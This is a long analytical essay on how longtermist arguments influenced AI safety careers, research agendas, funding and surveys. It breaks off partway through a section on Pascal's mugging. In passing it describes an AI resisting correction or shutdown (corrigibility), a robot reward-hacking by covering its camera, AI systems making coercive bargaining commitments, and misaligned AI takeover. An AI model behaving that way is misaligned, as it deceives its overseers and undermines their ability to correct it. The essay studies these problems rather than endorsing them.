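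Todd's reasons in the interview were mostly about urgency. He compared the arrival of advanced AI to the Industrial Revolution happening ten times faster, and said that "even on a selfish level" he felt less stressed when he was doing his part. Listeners could act on these reasons without an opinion about distant future generations, whereas the guide introduces future generations well before AI. The difference may simply reflect the format, since an interview about a careers book leaves less room for moral philosophy than a long chapter does.

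### Counting career changes

80,000 Hours reports "thousands of recorded career changes" across all causes. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives results by programme, with no total for moves into AI safety. It knew of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. These opportunities included volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs, and the board also covers other causes. Staff expected the true number to be up to three times as high, because people report placements late or not at all.

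The headhunting programme, which gives employers lists of promising candidates, uses a stricter measure of its influence. From its restart in 2023 to mid-2025, it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. Fifteen of these came in the first half of 2025, and in each of those the employer hired someone it hadn't been considering and who hadn't otherwise applied. Such a hire is better evidence of influence than a click on a job advertisement, though the person might have found similar work elsewhere. The advising team held 1,317 calls in 2024 and received an average rating of 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness, though people can find a call useful without changing their careers.

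None of these figures can be turned into a share of the AI safety workforce, which one 2025 estimate put at about 1,100 full-time people. The placements cover several causes, and some people may appear in more than one programme's count. Survey respondents who say 80,000 Hours influenced them have to guess what they would have done otherwise, and the same decision can also be credited to friends, books and other organisations. Koehler, who was studying philosophy when a friend invited her to an effective altruism conference, doubts that she would otherwise be trying hard to do good, but says it is hard to be certain.

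Even a genuine career change may not be evidence that the argument about future generations persuaded anyone. Neel Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate sceptical of longtermism when 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him find internships. He concluded, independently of longtermism, that AGI posed a real risk to people alive today, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally. He credits the advice with making safety research seem "a more concrete and realistic career path". Although longtermism had helped put AI on his advisers' list, he didn't need to accept it to follow their advice.

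## What research agendas took from the argument

Neel Nanda took up AI safety research without accepting longtermism. Similarly, a research problem that one person chose because of the far future may later seem just as pressing to someone who worries only about the next thirty years. Agendas differ a good deal, sometimes within a single institute, in whether people would have picked the same problems without the premise of a vast future, if their other beliefs about AI had stayed the same.

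### Institutes that began with the far future

For many years MIRI described its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. In its 2014 technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems closer to mathematical logic than to machine learning. One was logical uncertainty, or how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove. Another was how a system could trust a successor whose reasoning it is too limited to check. A third was corrigibility, or how to design an AI that lets its operators correct it or switch it off even when that would stop it reaching its goal.

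These problems follow from a forecast that AI could become far more capable than people and then be very hard to correct, so its designers might get only one attempt. None of them depends on how many people will ever live. Anyone who accepts this forecast has a reason to study corrigibility, even if they care only about their own family. Concern for the far future may help explain why MIRI's staff were working on safety in the 2000s, when most researchers thought such systems were many decades off. A change of forecast also led MIRI to put policy and public communication ahead of technical research in 2024, because its leaders doubted that alignment research would succeed in time.

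Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, described its subject as big-picture questions about humanity and its prospects. In 2013 its researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that a civilisation able to capture the Sun's output could launch probes to millions of galaxies with a few hours' worth of that energy. An institute would probably study this only if it cared about the very long run. But its staff also did work that would interest a minister with no concern for the distant future. They helped to survey machine-learning researchers about when AI would outperform people, and in 2018 Allan Dafoe wrote an agenda there on how governments and companies might manage advanced AI.

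The premise most directly shaped the agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford. Its researchers asked how to do the most good with limited resources, and the first part of their agenda was about longtermism. They studied whether creating happy people makes the world better, how to act when the distant effects of an action are unknowable, and whether philanthropists should spend now or invest for later. Much of this work would lose its practical urgency if the future were not vast. The institute did almost no technical work on AI, so it influenced that research mostly through the donors and advisers who read its papers.

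The Center on Long-Term Risk also starts from the size of the future, but its staff worry mainly about how much suffering a vast future could contain. Jesse Clifton's 2019 agenda for the centre focuses on conflict between advanced AI systems. For example, two systems bargaining for rival governments might each irrevocably commit to attacking unless they get 60% of a disputed resource. Together they demand 120%, so both attack, although each side would have preferred an even split. One proposed remedy is a "surrogate goal". Designers would make a system care about a worthless object as well as its real goals, so that a blackmailer would gain just as much by threatening the object, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out.

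A diplomat might fund this research to prevent an ordinary war. But ranking it above preventing extinction probably requires believing both that the future could be vast and that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. The centre's staff and Bostrom could agree on the number of future lives and still recommend different research.

### Problems in ordinary engineering terms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave machine-learning researchers a list of problems they could work on without holding any view about the far future. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other machine-learning errors. Its running example is a cleaning robot.

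- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers its camera so that it can't see any mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it shouldn't try out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

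"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes problems that anyone who sells robots has a reason to solve. It leaves out the far future, although two of its six authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and knew the argument about future generations well. They may have omitted it because the problems were worth solving without it, or because they expected it to put off machine-learning researchers.

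A talk by Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI suggests that the far future gave the funder a reason to want the field, but that its grantees' work also depended on a nearer time horizon and on what professors already knew how to study. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said that the funder wanted a field of people thinking about how AI could affect "the long run trajectory of human civilization". The two technical areas he singled out were reward learning, in which a system learns what people want by interacting with them, and reliability in situations unlike those a system met in training. His example of unreliability was a classifier that misidentified a slightly altered picture of a panda. A major test for any project was whether it would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about 20 years. Dewey also said that the funder's interests were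 somewhat unusual and hard to explain, though it had been easier than expected to find projects that both it and academics thought worthwhile.

The engineering language also has drawbacks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for difficulties that the original categories miss. An accident was originally defined as a departure from what the designer wanted, which excludes a system that harms others while doing exactly what its designer wanted, such as an effective tool for spying on dissidents.

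Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, favour defining AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They observe that people in the field tend to define it more narrowly, by catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalises work on bias and privacy. So the premise of a vast future may have influenced which problems people called "safety", even where it didn't determine which technical problems researchers worked on.

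### A worksheet for existential risk

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the machine-learning researchers Hendrycks and Mazeika tried to reconnect everyday research with existential risk. They thought that much safety research aimed to reduce this risk but that the literature rarely analysed it carefully. They borrowed concepts from industries that manage dangerous systems, including "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four.

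This is one of the few places where the length of the future enters the technical reasoning. Assuming for simplicity that the annual chance of catastrophe is constant, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that each extra nine of safety (from 99% to 99.9% a year, for example) makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so the returns to more safety don't diminish steeply. The last column below adds what the same improvement is worth to someone who expects to live another 50 years.

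| Annual chance of extinction | Average time until extinction | Chance of extinction within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.05% |

The first improvement cuts that person's risk by 34 percentage points, the second by about four and the third by less than half a point. If future generations count, the gains grow instead, from 900 extra years to 9,000 and then 90,000. The first improvement is worth making either way, but when society should stop paying for more depends on whether future generations count. That premise may therefore matter less for choosing a problem than for deciding when it is solved well enough.

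Another of their formulas, which is less helpful, multiplies the severity of a hazard by people's exposure and vulnerability to it, then divides by their ability to cope. Nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe, so the divisor is zero and the risk is "limitlessly great". Every existential hazard therefore gets the same infinite score, which doesn't help a researcher choose which one to work on. To set priorities, they use importance, neglectedness and tractability, as Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours do.

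The guide ends with an "X-Risk Sheet" of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. The first eight cover long-term effects. Researchers explain how the work reduces existential risk, directly or indirectly, and describe a future in which it could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life". They also tick boxes if, for example, the method relies on human reliability or makes a system less useful. Six more cover the balance between safety and general capabilities, because a technique that makes models safer may also make them more powerful. One of the six requires researchers to name a way their work could bring existential risks closer. Researchers can use the last question to note any doubts.

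Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One paper trains image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures to make them harder for attackers to fool. On its sheet, they reason that a powerful AI pursuing a flawed objective would search for the flaws much as an attacker does, so the same kind of training might one day protect objectives too. They concede that the paper's way of measuring an alteration may be irrelevant to this. The original researchers had ordinary security reasons for their work, so an existential rationale that others added afterwards isn't needed to explain why they chose the problem.

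Some researchers did use the sheet. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) includes one that presents better forecasting as a way to improve institutions' decisions and reduce the risk of conflict. The sheet in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) is more cautious, attributing any reduction in existential risk to detecting unsafe systems rather than building safe ones. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, includes a scenario in which terrorists use AI to help make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the first and last papers, and the sheet doesn't seem to have become routine outside their circle.

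The *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* also offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, the same amount it offered for the best papers. A sheet from that period is therefore weak evidence of why anyone did the research.

### When the stakes point away from extinction

Hendrycks and Mazeika took reducing existential risk as the goal, as Bostrom had in Maxipok, his rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* retains the premise that the future could be vast but rejects Maxipok.

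The essay splits the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if that happens. The subscript *b* marks what happens if one does nothing useful, and *x* marks the action. The gain from acting is then

(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. For the world state that would end the risk from bioterrorism at a cost to all later civilisation, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, but only the first counts under Maxipok. The second term can also be a reason to act. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, making every surviving future 1% better is worth as much as cutting the risk by 0.9 percentage points.

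Bostrom's rule would still be safe to follow if the second term were always tiny. This would be true under a premise the essay calls Dichotomy, which says that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one worth almost nothing and one worth a great deal, and that no action can produce a future in between.

Forethought disputes the view that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become a near-best one. It argues that a dictator who lived forever might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Very rich people might also spend their surplus on temples to a favourite god.

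Another view is that value has a ceiling, so most decent futures come close to it. Forethought grants that a happy, peaceful solar system seems to have at least a significant share of all the value one could hope for. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since ten times as much torture is plausibly ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one good solar system is nearly as good as things can get, while suffering can keep growing with the number of systems, even a one-in-10²² chance of the worst case would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this would have an even stronger reason than the Center on Long-Term Risk to worry about astronomical suffering, and no reason to follow Maxipok.

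A defender of Dichotomy could also claim that the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than any other likely use, so that everything else is worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this claim but says that Dichotomy wouldn't follow from it. If several groups divide up space and only some of them use their share in the best way, the future could have 10%, 40% or 90% of its possible value. People could then do good by increasing the share that goes to those groups.

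Forethought points out that someone who cared only about the survival of "human-originating civilization" would have little reason to work on alignment, because an AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation that counts as one. Forethought also disputes the claim that only extinction has permanent effects, which is defended on the grounds that even empires and world wars eventually fade. It argues that AI systems can copy themselves exactly and could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that a group that settled a distant star might be able to defend it against much stronger rivals. Forethought considers such a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. That judgement has no track record behind it, and the case for the new agenda depends heavily on it.

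The essay recommends working on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the legal rights of digital minds, rules for claiming resources in space, and preventing any one company or country from dominating advanced AI. It also suggests delaying some irreversible decisions, for instance by temporarily banning space settlement or requiring governments to renew major treaties from time to time.

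Research depends more on the premise of a vast future when it shifts from preventing extinction to improving the quality of the future. An AI that kills everyone matters to everyone alive today, but few of them have any stake in who owns other star systems. Someone who cares only about the present would still support some of the research on the future's quality, above all the work against concentrated power.

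### What studies of the field have found

Research agendas alone can't show how the reasons given in them spread. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how people in the field form and pass on beliefs through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are "foundational" to AI safety. They argue that the people these ideas drew together now form a single community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The workshop's prizes for discussing existential risk fit this description well.

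Their study shows that the ideas were present throughout the field, but not that they determined anyone's choices. Ahmed gave some evidence on that question in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview. She had met people in effective altruism merchandise who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." She also said that some computer science professors had used FTX Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Account (C), on which the stakes were mostly a label, fits these people. Even so, the argument may have affected the professors' research through the donor's beliefs.

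*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026) measures how separate AI safety research is from research on AI ethics, which deals with problems such as bias, accountability and discrimination. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

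They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. About 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

Safety and ethics researchers are further apart than chance would make them, but some of the numbers are less striking than they look. The most connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which suggests that the link depends on a few people, but the figure is still 53% when the labels are shuffled. Over half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers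 worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, so conference proceedings may miss some of the field's most insular parts.

### Did the far future crowd out present harms?

Some critics think the division harms people. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), wrote in 2022 that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. In Roytburg and Miller's summary of the wider objection, which they call the Distraction Argument, focusing on unlikely future catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from harms that AI is already doing, disproportionately to marginalised communities. Critics say this makes those communities wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

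Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" for a group of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces these ideologies back to eugenics and argues that they supply much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that DeepMind's founders took from it the idea that superintelligence would be the pivotal event in human history. Torres added that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic of discussion today if these ideologies had never existed.

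If Torres is right, far-future reasoning had a larger effect on the race to build AI than on any safety agenda. It probably influenced several founders, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million helped OpenAI when it was still small. But Torres acknowledges that Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested billions because they expected to make money. Once language models became profitable, companies would have had a reason to build more capable ones whatever their founders had read. Far-future reasoning may have started the race some years earlier, though nobody has measured how many.

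The objection that existential risk distracts from AI's present harms had received little academic attention before *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzed it alongside two other popular objections. The usual reply is that people can worry about both kinds of harm, and that attention to one may even help with the other. Whether that's true depends on which resource is assumed to be scarce.

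*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but left them just as worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems. However, the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, and they didn't require participants to choose between concerns, as a legislator with time for only one AI bill must.

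The critics' case looks weak for philanthropic money. When Open Philanthropy's staff decided how much to spend on AI safety, they compared it with malaria nets, farm animals and pandemic preparedness. If they had never heard of Bostrom, most of the money would probably have gone to those causes or stayed invested, and little of it would have gone to research on biased algorithms.

The effect on researchers' time is harder to judge. The conference data contain slightly more ethics papers than safety papers, so safety clearly hasn't replaced ethics, but there might have been even more ethics papers if fellowships and prizes hadn't drawn students towards existential risk. A professor who uses a grant to study deception in language models can't spend the same semester auditing a hiring system. To settle this, someone would have to follow students who narrowly won or missed such fellowships and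 see what the unsuccessful ones worked on instead.

The critics' case is strongest on policy, where places are limited. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing both Ahmed's paper and the TESCREAL paper, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views they were crowding out. Roytburg and Miller complain that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics ignored long-term catastrophe. Their complaint about the Safety Report is overstated, since it has a section on bias. But a congressional office with one fellow working on AI will hear mostly about the risks that fellow knows best, and longtermist donors have paid for many of these fellows.

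## What surveys and message tests say about motives

Researchers who study motives often treat three questions as one: whether someone accepts longtermism, whether it drew them into the field, and whether they would leave without it. The answers can differ. Neel Nanda, for example, entered the field without accepting longtermism. Someone else could join because of "Astronomical Waste", come to expect a catastrophe within ten years, and stay after losing interest in the far future. Most surveys cover acceptance, a few include some evidence on recruitment, and apparently none covers whether AI safety researchers would leave.

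### Who accepts longtermism

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, regularly surveys the movement. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism and 17.7% disagreed. The next survey ran in November and December 2022, as FTX was collapsing, and about 3,000 people rated its list of causes. It also added some more specific statements, and the table shows the responses to four of them, from Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey*.

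| Statement (paraphrased) | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters more in doing good than our effects on the very long-term future | 46% | 37% |
| I'm comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact work | 66% | 19% |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I'm then more likely to have no impact | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds or other nonbiological beings | 27% | 43% |

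The first statement is close to strong longtermism, so the fall from 68.5% may reflect its wording more than a change in people's views. More people somewhat agreed or somewhat disagreed with it than were neutral, which suggests the community is split into two camps.

Account (A), on which the stakes are decisive even at tiny probabilities, requires people to accept the first statement and also to let expected value decide when they will almost certainly achieve nothing. Only 37% endorsed risk neutrality, so at most 37% accepted both, and probably fewer, since the correlations among the four statements were only 0.21 to 0.47. The 66% who were comfortable with low probabilities are only weak evidence for (A), because the statement didn't specify how low, and respondents may have had in mind anything from one in ten to one in a billion.

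People who reasoned as (A) describes would also want nearly all the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes. *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss 2025) reports that respondents to the latest wave would, on average, give about 35% to longtermist causes, 37% to near-term causes that help people and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. Even those who considered themselves highly engaged would give longtermist causes only 38.9% on average. A few respondents would give everything to one cause.

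Longtermism is associated with support for AI safety. In the 2022 data, agreement with the long-term statement correlated at 0.457 with a preference for longtermist over near-term causes. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation (0.457² ≈ 0.21), though noisy measures probably understate the relationship. Comfort with low probabilities predicted the preference about equally well, and Moss suspects that supporters of the two kinds of cause differ more over what counts as good evidence than over the long term itself.

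Agreement with each of the four statements was associated with higher ratings for AI risk, but much more weakly with ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security. This counts somewhat against account (C). If "longtermism" were just a name for worrying about catastrophes, people who endorsed it should have worried more about pandemics and nuclear war as well. But people may pick up both the philosophy and the concern about AI from the same friends.

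Growing acceptance of longtermism can't explain AI's recent rise. In the 2024 wave, which about 1,850 people answered, AI risk caught up with global health as the top cause, while average agreement with the long-term statement fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Progress in AI is the obvious explanation, and it fits (B). The share of highly engaged respondents, who rate AI higher, also grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, but AI ratings rose among less engaged people too over that period.

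One reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would count AI risk as longtermist when so many people expect trouble within ten years. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category. But the category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who worried about AI only because of the danger to people alive today would have had to put it there too.

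### What effective altruists think their peers believe

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It separately surveyed about 250 effective altruists who didn't do technical alignment work but spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the effective altruists responded to statements about longtermism, while the alignment researchers answered questions about their own field, such as when they expected AGI. The results therefore don't show how many alignment researchers are longtermists.

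About 25% of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes "should be the primary focus in effective altruism", and about 45% disagreed. Roughly 30% had a positive view of the movement's shift towards such causes, and 35% didn't. David Moss of Rethink Priorities disputed the conclusion that active members were lukewarm about longtermism. In his data, over 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations had put AI and biosecurity first. The two results are compatible, because someone can work on AI safety and still think the movement shouldn't have a primary focus.

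AE Studio also asked respondents to guess how other effective altruists would answer. They expected more than 40% to agree with each of the two statements, which considerably overestimated their peers' longtermism. Because people tend to give answers they expect others to approve of, an effect called social desirability, those who overestimate their colleagues' longtermism have a reason to overstate their own.

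People in the field may be franker about their motives in less formal settings than in a survey from their funder. In *People working on x-risks*, a forum thread about what emotionally motivates them, one researcher claimed their motivation was "5% internalized consequences", 45% intellectual curiosity and 50% status. The researcher was "sort of joking", and added that thinking about what was at stake helped in very unmotivated moments.

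The alignment sample illustrates selection effects, which arise when the people who answer a survey differ from the people it is meant to describe. AE Studio recruited through posts on two forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One respondent heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a programme that was short of money, and took part largely to earn it a donation, despite doubting that they counted as an alignment researcher. This respondent later found in the data that about 75% of those who had never published an alignment paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with 55% of those who had. AE Studio pointed out that only 7 of 124 participants said they were involved with the camp, but the measured support for a pause still depends a good deal on who is counted as an alignment researcher.

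### What brought people in

Open Philanthropy came closest to asking about recruitment. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* gives the basic question as "What was important in your journey towards longtermist priority work?" On one measure, respondents gave organisations about 40% of the credit, conversations and other contact with particular people 30%, books and other content 15%, and local groups and discussion forums 10%.

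The strongest influences included 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute and three writers: Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his work on poverty and animals. Bostrom's writing helped bring people in, but the list doesn't show which of his arguments did so. "Astronomical Waste" is about the size of the future, while *Superintelligence* gives many reasons to worry about AI this century. Singer's inclusion suggests that a more general wish to do good brought some people in.

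The sample limits what one can infer about people outside it. Staff mostly invited people whom they or their advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good, and Rose describes the results as "primarily data about success stories". The list didn't include people whom the argument had repelled, and it probably included few who worked on AI safety purely for near-term reasons, since Open Philanthropy was looking for people in longtermist work.

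Respondents may also misremember their motives. On average, they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and thought 16 would have been the best age. Open Philanthropy warned that respondents might remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were, or want to appear to have always been sympathetic. Someone who drifted into AI safety because of a flatmate could similarly sincerely remember being convinced by an essay.

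Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* has evidence that relies less on people's explanations of themselves. It found that 42% of effective altruists had changed their main cause since joining, and that 54% of those, or nearly 23% of the whole sample, had moved towards the long-term future or reducing catastrophic and existential risk. Most of those who changed cause had left global poverty, so they don't look like people who already feared AI and wanted a respectable reason for it, as (C) might lead one to expect. But arguments, friends and job openings could each have prompted the change, and one commenter on a later wave of the survey pointed out that longtermist causes got most of the money for building the movement.

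### What strangers make of the word

In three pilot studies, Rethink Priorities also tested how the public responds to this language. In one, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of causes and rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to each. For AI, some read about making it safe through research and regulation, and others read about preventing threats that could end in human extinction. The more controversial descriptions were generally less popular, with a large difference for digital minds and factory farming and almost none for pandemics.

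In another study, about 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked or disliked a set of terms on a seven-point scale. Each person was randomly assigned to see only the terms, only descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism scored poorly in all three conditions, and people picked it most often as their least favourite. Most of the other terms became more popular with a description, but longtermism didn't, so an unfamiliar name can't fully explain its low ratings.

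The remaining study gave about 1,200 British adults both names and descriptions. AI safety averaged 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, with pandemic preparedness about the same. Longtermism averaged 4.75, still above the midpoint of 4, so people liked it a little.

A gap of 1.25 points is hard to interpret. It is enormous if nearly everyone answers 5 or 6, but fairly modest if answers are spread over the whole scale. Rethink Priorities also estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, while the comparison between AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction was nearly even, at 51%. But each participant rated several items, which encourages comparison and may have widened the gaps. To estimate how many people each term would attract by itself, researchers would have to show each person only one. Rethink Priorities advised against drawing strong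 conclusions before it had replicated the results with more framings.

These tests are some evidence against (C), though they don't show why anyone joined the field. The word was a poor choice if people in the movement wanted an appealing label for work they would have done anyway, so at least some of them probably used it because they believed in the idea. But they could also have misjudged its appeal. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of its results, and the forecasts were wrong on four, including a 72% forecast that the British would prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety".

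Moss also mentions unpublished research in which the public's doubts about whether anyone can influence the far future mattered more than a lack of concern for future generations. People with these doubts reject Bostrom's third premise, that what people do now can change the odds, but may accept the other three.

### AI researchers outside the movement

Few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, while about 4% mentioned alignment and control and 11% malicious use.

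The 3% figure doesn't show that the other 97% dismiss the danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 78% of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A researcher could agree with that and still name misinformation as the greatest worry. Both samples may also be unrepresentative, since Field's was small and fewer than one in ten of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey.

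AI researchers have as much reason as anyone to fear for their children, and presumably at least as much technical curiosity. If those motives were enough to make existential risk a priority, as (C) suggests, more researchers should have put it first. Something else must distinguish the people who work on it, which could be the argument about the future or a higher estimate of the danger. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers had selected people who took such risks seriously, but anyone who believes that figure has a strong reason to work on AI even without considering future generations.

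The same people wanted somewhat more effort put into improving the quality of the long-run future, and on average slightly less into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. So some of them apparently still consider the far future when choosing among AI problems.

### Would they leave without it?

The closest evidence on motives comes from a supplementary survey of about 600 effective altruists, which Rethink Priorities ran between December 2023 and January 2024. Most said the movement's abstract ideas had drawn them in more than its specific causes had. Elsey and Moss report that 57.2% thought they would at least probably have joined even if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time, while 31.5% thought they probably would not have.

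A particular cause may have been necessary for almost a third, but that cause could have been malaria as easily as AI. The "ideas" included the general aim of doing as much good as possible, which many people hold without being longtermists. Someone who would never have joined effective altruism without its work on AI might now stay in AI safety regardless of what happens to the movement or its philosophy.

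More recent work hasn't filled the gap. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) includes questions for AI safety and ethics researchers about their field, collaborators and years of experience, which help describe the workforce but not its motives. It would be more useful to ask AI safety researchers what job they would take if they came to believe that only people alive today mattered, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. The second question matters because a longtermist who puts the chance at 25% may have no reason to change jobs, while one who puts it at 0.01% probably does.

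Without such a survey, (B) and (C) are hard to tell apart. (A) can describe only a minority of effective altruists, because few endorse risk neutrality. (B) fits many of the people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020. Most of them reported influences from about 2015 to 2018, when fewer people expected powerful AI soon. (C) may better describe people who have joined since 2022. Support for AI safety has kept growing within the movement while agreement with longtermism has not, so newer supporters probably have other reasons for supporting it.

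## Formal arguments about tiny probabilities of vast value

In the 2022 survey, slightly more effective altruists rejected risk neutrality than endorsed it. Philosophers have since worked out the implications of rejecting it in some detail, and they are harder to accept than most people expect. The dispute directly affects account (A), because anyone who treats the size of the future as decisive, however small the probability, has to accept fanaticism or something very close to it.

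### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, which grew out of a worry about machines. It imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. The number in the threat has a fourth arrow, which makes it far larger still.

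A sensible person gives the threat a very low probability, but it may not be low enough to offset the stakes. Under a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. A few symbols can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer, though he wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay. He feared that an AI built to calculate expected values this way would pay.

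Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaced the threat with a promise and made the arithmetic explicit. Pascal values every happy day equally and considers his wallet worth one such day. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

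In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. The stranger's argument relies on realistic guesses about how an everyday act might, with a minute probability, affect the future of humanity, so the problem can arise without any belief in magic.

### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing Pascal's mugger on principle has unwelcome consequences. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on.

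| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
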